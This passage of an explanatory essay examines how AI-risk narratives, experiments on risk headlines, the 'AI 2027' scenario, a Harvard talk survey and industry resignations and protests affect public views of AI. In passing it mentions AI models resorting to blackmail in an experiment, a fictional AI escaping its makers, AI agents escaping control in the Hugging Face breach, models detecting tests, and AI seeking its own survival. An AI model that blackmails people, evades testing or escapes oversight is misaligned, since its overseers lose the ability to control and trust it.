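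Some researchers also fear that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

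In two of the experiments, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected their views of present harms, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
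| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three or four tests would seem significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold (69 × 0.05). Only one of the seven results in the table fits the distraction theory, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

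This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both at once, at least for a few minutes after reading some headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten investigators, for example, can't assign all ten full-time to both extinction risk and biased hiring software.

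### The "doomsday" packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions. They surveyed 815 Americans before and after each read seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products, written either with or without human terms. The choice of words made little or no difference to their opinions.

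The other 97 people received what Hou and colleagues called the "doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on an experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail. After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing.

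Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. The people who read the neutral packets are a better comparison because packets were assigned at random. The table's neutral column is a simple average of the four neutral groups, and all answers were on five-point scales.

| Opinion | Change after "doomsday" packet | Change after neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
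| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can prevent harm from AI | −0.32 | +0.19 | −0.51 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.54 | +0.40 |

The last row seems odd, because people worried slightly less about losing control after reading about catastrophes. The explanation is probably that they answered different questions the second time. Before reading, they had to say whether people might rely too much on AI, which is easy to agree with. Afterwards, they had to say whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among the "doomsday" readers, so the packet probably did make them more worried than they would otherwise have been. (The difference is about half as large if we compare them only with people who read about language models.)

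Half a point is a fairly large change from a few pages of reading. But unlike a film, the packet combined several kinds of persuasion, including general arguments, an experiment and a story about a famous scientist with regrets, so we can't tell which of them worked. On average, the packet did not change people's views on whether AI would replace human workers, which suggests that it did not simply make them more negative about AI in general.

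### Two stories written to warn people

Some of the people most worried about AI have turned their arguments into stories. *AI 2027*, which a small group, the AI Futures Project, published online in April 2025, describes the next few years month by month. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. Readers can choose between an ending in which the companies keep racing and AI wipes out humanity, and one in which they slow down and keep control.

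AI 2027 is a scenario written by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group based it on forecasts and on war games in which people played companies and governments, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, but it is harder to find evidence that it changed any particular decision.

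The argument for presenting the forecast as a story is that it forces the forecaster to be specific. A description of what happens in a particular month can turn out to be wrong, while a prediction that AI will "transform society" hardly can. Readers were also invited to write competing scenarios. Being specific is an advantage over most warnings, but it helps only if people later check the predictions.

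Critics have objected that the scenario, like any long chain of plausible steps, is unlikely to happen exactly as written. The blogger titotal also argued that the forecasting model behind it predicted very fast progress almost regardless of some of its inputs, and the authors accepted some of his criticisms.

The title caused a further misunderstanding. When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was roughly the year they considered most likely for AI to reach the crucial level of ability, but some of them expected it to take longer. Few readers will gather from a title that an event can be more likely in 2027 than in any other year and still probably happen later. For example, if the chance is 20 per cent in 2027, 5 per cent before then, and 15 per cent in each of the five years after, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 75 per cent chance that the event comes later.

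*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, followed in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Most of it is argument, but the middle part is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that built it and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 against treating fiction as evidence, and he and Soares tell readers not to take the story's details as a prediction. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can't predict the moves but can be confident you will lose.

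That is a reasonable defence of the story, although it assumes that we will face a much stronger opponent, which is the main point in dispute. Some critics agree that AI is dangerous but think the book is far too certain. The disclaimer may also have less effect than intended, since readers in Green and Brock's experiments responded to fiction much as they did to fact.

### An evening at Harvard

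On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk about the book at Harvard, and he and the moderator, Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares 2026). They asked people to choose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Between the two surveys, the audience heard a 13-minute talk and a longer conversation in which Kestin raised objections, and then asked questions.

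About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Of these, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one, and 54 did not change. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent, but the average, using the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. However, the organisers asked about previous knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

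The audience was also very unusual, so we can't infer from it how the general public would respond. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was about 50 per cent before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave an average of 16 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

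We can still learn something about this audience, even though it was self-selected. The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news probably doesn't explain the change, whereas it could have affected the household survey about *The Day After*. Something about the evening probably made people give higher answers. It may have been the arguments, a wish to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, or the effect of answering the same question twice. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than the others, the average change would be too high.

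A control group would have helped with some of this. The organisers could have taken everyone who wanted to come and randomly assigned half of them to a talk on another subject. They could have surveyed both groups twice, and again a month later to see whether the effect lasted.

Kestin and Soares found that people also became more confident in their answers, and took this as a sign of updated beliefs. But false stories about companies had also made people more confident. The Harvard survey can't show whether the audience's estimates became more accurate. An increase from 50 to 57 per cent would be an improvement if the true probability were 95 per cent, but would make the estimate worse if it were 5 per cent.

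Specialists' views seem harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academic researchers, and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. These included a summary of the risks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe, and an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional scenario. Participants' opinions changed only slightly, if at all, and in much the same way whichever text they read.

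One participant complained that a reading had no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Russell's calmer summary received the best ratings. But only 87 people reached the questions after the readings, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also found that 63 per cent of participants knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A short explanation of ideas like this might do more to inform specialists than a frightening scenario.

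### Stories that help people notice more

Most of these experiments measure whether people become more worried. A story might be more useful if it helped them think of dangers they had missed. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people listed possible harms from medical AI. Some had read a story about the technology, some had also discussed it, and a control group had done neither.

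Nearly four-fifths of the control group's answers fell into three categories: worse health, loss of a service, and loss of privacy. People who had read a story gave more varied answers, and those who had also discussed it gave the most varied. Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories, was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for the story and 3.7 for the story with discussion. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives the equivalent number of equally common kinds of harm, which is about 5, 8 and 13.

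A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better, because some of them may be very unlikely. But using stories this way is promising for engineers who have to think of ways a product could fail, and it doesn't depend on making anyone afraid. The discussion seems to have helped at least as much as the story, so people who watch a film together and then discuss what it left out may learn more than people who watch alone.

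Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, based on reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They often missed failures that began earlier, when a company collected its data or decided to release the product. Stories about rogue machines could make these earlier failures even easier to miss, just as stories about Boisjoly can hide years of ordinary decisions at NASA.

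### After the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 gave the public a real story about AI agents escaping control. It would be difficult to tie any particular change in public opinion to the breach, though it is natural to expect some change. Hou and colleagues collected their last answers in May, and the Harvard talk took place in March, so neither can show its effect. The news also came out over several weeks, through statements from the companies, reports by investigators and later a lawsuit, so a poll from August may have included some people who knew the whole story and others who had heard nothing.

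If a pollster finds more concern about AI in autumn 2026 than in spring, the breach is one possible cause, but so are new products, worries about jobs and political arguments about regulation. The best evidence would come from asking the same people the same questions before and after the breach, and also asking what they had heard about it. Even then, people who follow AI news closely may differ from people who don't, as viewers of *The Day After* may have differed from those who watched something else.

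Researchers could test how the telling of the breach affects people's views by giving everyone the same facts but different accounts of them. Some would read an account like Ajeya Cotra's, in which the breach is a step towards AI takeover, and others one like Heidy Khlaaf's, in which a company neglected basic engineering. Both accounts might make people want stricter rules, Cotra's by making them more afraid of AI and Khlaaf's by making them less willing to trust the companies that make it.

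*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of a representative sample of Americans. It found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These associations don't prove that changing someone's trust would change their views on regulation. But if trust does affect those views, an incident that damages trust in AI companies could increase support for regulation even among people who think a catastrophe is no more likely than before.

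## Who are the exemplars of AI development, and what do their stories do?

People who leave AI companies in protest can damage trust in those companies, much as an incident can, and journalists have begun to treat some of them as heroes. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon. All three warned that AI could be catastrophic, but they gave up very different things to do so. In February 2026 a company, Anthropic, also became the hero of a story when it refused the Pentagon's terms for using its AI.

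### What they gave up

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words would affect the company. He also said that Google had acted responsibly and that his age was one reason for retiring, so he gave up fairly little and accused nobody. People listened because he had helped to invent the technology and said that part of him regretted his life's work, which few inventors do.

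Hinton has put the chance that AI will take over at 10 to 20 per cent. Asianet Newsable's *'Everyone Dies'* includes his remark that this is "just a wild guess". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several resignations from AI companies and gives Hinton's figure without the remark.

Kokotajlo, who later led the group that wrote *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he reckoned his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The news site Vox exposed the agreements that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the clause and let former employees, including Kokotajlo, keep their shares.

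In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked companies to stop silencing critics, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

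Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pre-training, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that the whistleblower left after four months, when staff had to stay for six to receive their first Anthropic shares. He could easily have waited, so his decision to leave is better evidence of his motives than a larger loss he could not have avoided. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so those shares probably gave him a reason to keep quiet.

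His argument was more careful than most summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but not fake, and said private companies should not make such decisions alone. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared the pressure to race would lead to corners being cut.

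The story began to lose these details within two days. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he spent those years at two companies, with only four months at Anthropic. Mills and NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* call him a whistleblower in their headlines, but he revealed no secrets about either company. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database, lists the resignation as an AI incident or hazard. Anyone who uses the database to count incidents could mistake a warning about AI for something an AI system did.

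### Other departures

Journalists often list departures from AI companies together, although people leave for different reasons. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising.

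Hitzig's objection may be good, but it is not evidence about human extinction. Some prominent departures are not protests. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes a contest for talent in which John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper and Leike both went to work elsewhere in the industry, so a departure is not necessarily a vote against it.

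A former job can also give a warning more authority than it should. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* that he had not paid into his retirement savings for a decade and thought humanity more likely than not to have less than ten years left. Asianet Newsable correctly calls him a former Google engineer, but he left in 2014, so we can learn little about today's AI from his time there. In October 2026, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years at one in three. Origo's *Tíz éven belül kipusztulhat az emberiség* (2026), a Hungarian news report, points out that this is a personal estimate and that the account of his talk does not explain the statistical basis for it.

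### Why a sacrifice persuades

We believe people more readily when they speak against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read arguments about the powers of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Economists have a similar idea, called costly signalling, that an action can show what someone believes if a person who didn't believe it would lose too much by taking it.

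This matters for AI because many people suspect that warnings about it are advertising meant to make the products look powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Giving up his shares makes both claims easier to believe.

Knowing that a warning is sincere adds less evidence of danger than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as the warnings say. If it is, 20 in every 100 people at AI companies become sincerely alarmed and warn the public. If it isn't, 10 do so by mistake. In either case, another 10 give a warning because they want publicity.

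If you hear one of these warnings without knowing the motive, your estimate should rise to about 27 per cent (0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)). If a sacrifice convinces you that the speaker is honest, it should rise to about 33 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)). A larger sacrifice can't raise it any further, because the only remaining doubt is whether honest people in the industry are right. If only 4 in 100 became alarmed by mistake instead of 10, the same honest warning should raise your estimate to about 56 per cent. In this example, learning that the speaker has good judgement helps much more than learning that he is sincere.

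People have made large sacrifices for beliefs that were wrong. In 2011, some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping quit their jobs or spent their savings because they thought Judgement Day would come on 21 May. Coxon has far better grounds for his views, since he helped build the systems that worry him. He knows how companies train models and how often the models seem to detect that they are being tested. But whether AI will kill everyone also depends on methods nobody has invented yet and on what governments do, and a pre-training researcher has no special knowledge of those.

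Coxon's critics wanted evidence they could check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, admires him for giving up the shares, but complains that he offered no documents, named no project that should stop and proposed no law. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who feared that such a vague post would increase public anxiety and lead to bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News similarly said that Coxon had not accused either company of specific wrongdoing.

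This is partly unfair, because Coxon was criticising the direction of an industry, and no secret email could prove where it will lead. He also asked other researchers for something they could do, which was to demand different conditions before starting risky training runs. But the critics are right that outsiders had little to check. Roger Boisjoly could show photographs of blackened grease to NASA, and Kokotajlo could point to an agreement. Most people could weigh Coxon's warning only by his career and the shares he gave up.

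### Who gets heard

A researcher who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it, and nobody would report that she stayed in her job. If 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and the other 980 put it at 5 per cent, the average estimate is about 6 per cent. If five of those 20 resign and speak to the press, the public hears only the 50 per cent estimate, even though all five spoke honestly.

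The people who stay are also a biased sample. Some of the most worried researchers never apply for such jobs, and people who take the jobs may own shares that give them a reason to feel reassured. In the imaginary company, the 6 per cent figure could be too low for the same kind of reason that 50 per cent is too high.

Coxon's case is unusual because several people who stayed at Anthropic said he was right. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence. According to *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*, a Czech article on Euro.cz that draws on CNN, his colleague Samuel Marks said that people's doubts tend to get stronger as they become more senior.

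But Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that work. Those who answer a viral post are also likely to have strong views about it. An anonymous survey of everyone at the company, including the people who design and sell its products, would be more informative. Anthropic replied, as Euro.cz also reported, that it has always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks. This reply summarizes the company's public position but isn't evidence of what its staff think.

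Coxon and Hubinger share roughly the same fear but made opposite choices. Stanciuc describes their situation as a trap, because nobody thinks stopping alone would help if someone less careful would take the lead. Whether to resign therefore depends less on how dangerous AI is than on what would happen afterwards. Hubinger may do more good by staying if he can make the systems safer, and Coxon may do more by leaving if other people listen to him or if his work would have sped up the race, so we can learn little from a resignation about which of them is right.

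Objections inside a company usually become public only when something goes wrong. CNN (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and an outsider can't tell who is right.

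If she had persuaded OpenAI to drop the plan quietly, we would probably never have heard of her. The stories that reach us are mostly about people who failed to change things from the inside, so these stories make internal objections seem more futile than they are. An engineer who has heard only about resignations might give up on a manager who would have listened.

### More than a thousand signatures

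In July 2026, staff at several leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support ways of deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, while Euro.cz reports nearly 1,400. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

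The signatories kept their jobs and company shares, so signing showed less commitment than resigning in protest. But it is better evidence of how widely people in the industry share a concern, because more than a thousand signatories are less likely to be exceptions than one person who resigns. Signing together may also protect them from the resentment that colleagues sometimes feel towards a lone objector. When company leaders have signed too, signing is even safer for junior staff, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly they feel.

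We would also need to know how many people had the chance to sign. The 1,100 signatures would represent a majority of 2,000 people, but only about one in eighteen of 20,000. The letter's request was also much milder than Coxon's warning, so someone worried about job losses or cyberattacks could support it while thinking extinction very unlikely. A sceptic might add that the leading companies could benefit from a slowdown that kept smaller rivals from catching up.

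The letter attracted much less attention than Coxon did, although it had over a thousand names on it. This fits research findings that people become absorbed in stories with a main character, but the timing was also different. By September, people had had weeks to hear about the Hugging Face breach, and anger about the electricity used by data centres had been growing all year.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

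In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth $200 million to provide its AI model, Claude, to the Pentagon. The contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, American forces used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

What happened next is disputed. *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic complained to Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about its part in the raid. Anthropic said it had only discussed questions about its usage policy. *AI vs. the pentagon*, a jasmi.news blog post that follows the dispute to 1 March, mentions newer reporting that the real obstacle was a Pentagon plan to analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk.

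Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. Amodei replied the day before the deadline that the threats did not change the company's position: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". Hegseth went ahead with the designation and called Anthropic's conduct "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling" that put Silicon Valley ideology above American lives. The Trump administration said the federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology.

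Each side's argument could hold even if the other was acting in good faith. Pentagon officials said their own rules already required human judgement over the use of force, so Anthropic's extra wording was unnecessary. Anthropic wanted the limits written into its contract, where the Pentagon could not change them on its own. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that Friday night. Altman said it had the same two limits, but according to jasmi.news the contract let the Pentagon define what counted as surveillance or an autonomous weapon. Altman argued that a democratically elected government should decide such questions, not a private company.

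Altman's argument deserves more attention than it usually gets when Amodei is the hero of the story. Someone who cheers when a company refuses a government she dislikes should ask what she would say if it refused one she had voted for. But a company that declines to sell something does not stop a government from buying it elsewhere. Many people who doubted Anthropic's position also thought the punishment was extreme.

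Anthropic took a real risk, although its size was unclear. The contract was small for a company that had just raised $30 billion. The designation was much more threatening, because Hegseth implied that government suppliers would have to stop all business with Anthropic. jasmi.news first repeated this claim, then added a correction that the law covers only defence contracts. Amodei could not have been sure how far the administration would go.

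### "I don't think he's the hero"

The journalist Robert Wright writes in his newsletter, Nonzero, that by that Friday evening Amodei was a hero to civil libertarians, people who worry about AI safety, opponents of militarism and opponents of Trump. Wright gave Amodei great credit for standing up to Hegseth and hoped Anthropic would prevail. But he wrote, "I don't think he's the hero we're looking for", and gave three main reasons.

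Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He had written the month before that they have "legitimate uses in defending democracy" but that the technology was not yet reliable enough. He also wants democracies to use AI to gain a lasting military advantage over countries such as China. Wright considers the Venezuelan raid illegal, but Anthropic did not object to Claude's part in it. Wright would have preferred a contract that limited the Pentagon to uses lawful under both international and American law.

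His third reason concerns Anthropic's safety policy. The company had promised not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had good enough safeguards. In the week of the Pentagon dispute, it told *Time* it had dropped this promise. Its chief scientist said it didn't make sense to commit to this alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Wright suspects that Anthropic chose that week so the news would get less attention, and that pride in Amodei's stand helped calm unhappy staff. He offers no evidence for this from inside the company, and he doesn't claim that it was Amodei's only motive.

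Wright's first two points reveal a mistake by Amodei's admirers more than a fault in Amodei, who had published his views. People who opposed the Pentagon had assumed that he agreed with them about everything else. The charge of selective virtue is more serious. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans but not foreigners. In its dealings with the Pentagon, the company had rejected the argument that someone else would do it anyway, but it accepted that argument about its safety policy.

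One of Wright's readers replied that Amodei could have used that excuse with Hegseth but refused to, and faced real consequences for it. The reader thought that movements fail when their members demand moral purity, and that a person with no power can easily avoid moral compromise. The reader also thought it would be more productive to praise Amodei for what he does well than to respond by listing his faults.

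Wright and his reader are mostly answering different questions. The refusal can be admirable whatever else Amodei believes, just as LeMessurier was right to admit his error although he later misled the public. But someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic with powerful AI needs to predict what the company will do next year, and its bravery during one week is weak evidence of that. The change to its safety policy is at least as relevant, because it shows that the company will alter a promise when competition makes it hard to keep.

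A company is also a stranger exemplar than a person. Boisjoly had no customers to win over by testifying, but Anthropic sells its products to the public and competes for researchers, many of whom care about ethics. A refusal that costs it one contract could bring in business elsewhere. This doesn't mean it refused for that reason, but the possible gain makes its sacrifice weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's.

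### What changed afterwards

The clearest result came from Kokotajlo's refusal and Vox's reporting on the agreements. OpenAI changed its policy within weeks and released former employees from promises they had made. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The complaint was narrow, and documents proved it, so OpenAI could not deny the problem or say it was too hard to fix.

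In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. That September, California passed a law that forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger. Both address problems the Right to Warn letter described, but California was already debating AI safety laws when the letter came out, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The California law mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks, and it protects reports to managers and the authorities. It would probably not have protected a pre-training researcher who posted a general warning on X.

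Coxon's post passed 150 million views in two days, while Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. But the post can't have prompted the idea for the bill. Common Dreams reported a survey about the proposal that came out the day after Coxon resigned, so the proposal's main terms must already have existed.

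Lichtenberg suggests that the post spread partly because people were already angry about data centres, and partly through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which each repetition of a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so we can't conclude that Coxon was 150 times as credible as Sharma, or that he was only lucky.

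Some reports credited him with more. The headline of an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, says that his post delayed a trillion-dollar share offering. Altman had said that it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of concerns about AI safety. But according to the article, OpenAI may already have planned the delay. The Hugging Face breach was another obvious reason for concern about safety.

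Evidence about recruitment is even thinner. jasmi.news claimed in March that Anthropic's principles were winning over users and recruits, but gave no figures. Nobody seems to have published a count of researchers who resigned because of Coxon, or of people who turned down jobs at OpenAI because of Kokotajlo. An AI company could learn some of this by asking candidates why they applied or withdrew.

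The available surveys cannot show how Coxon affected public opinion, because they measure what Americans thought before his post could have had much effect.

| Survey | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 6% rank AI among their top two issues |
| Pew | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 52% are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 |
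| Data for Progress | Published 9 September 2026 | 68% of likely voters support a bill to pause advanced AI, and 25% oppose it |

Pew Research Center (2026) found that most of the rise in concern about AI among people aged 30 and over came between 2021 and 2023, before most of the famous resignations. Concern among younger adults has kept rising. Gallup (2026) found that young adults had become more sceptical about AI, but worries about jobs or dislike of the products could explain this as easily as stories about researchers could.

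Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* suggests that even a very persuasive hero might have little political effect. If 27 per cent of voters think extinction is likely, and 25 per cent think so but don't rank AI among their top two issues, then only about 2 per cent think so and do rank it that highly. So roughly 7 per cent of those who think extinction is likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.
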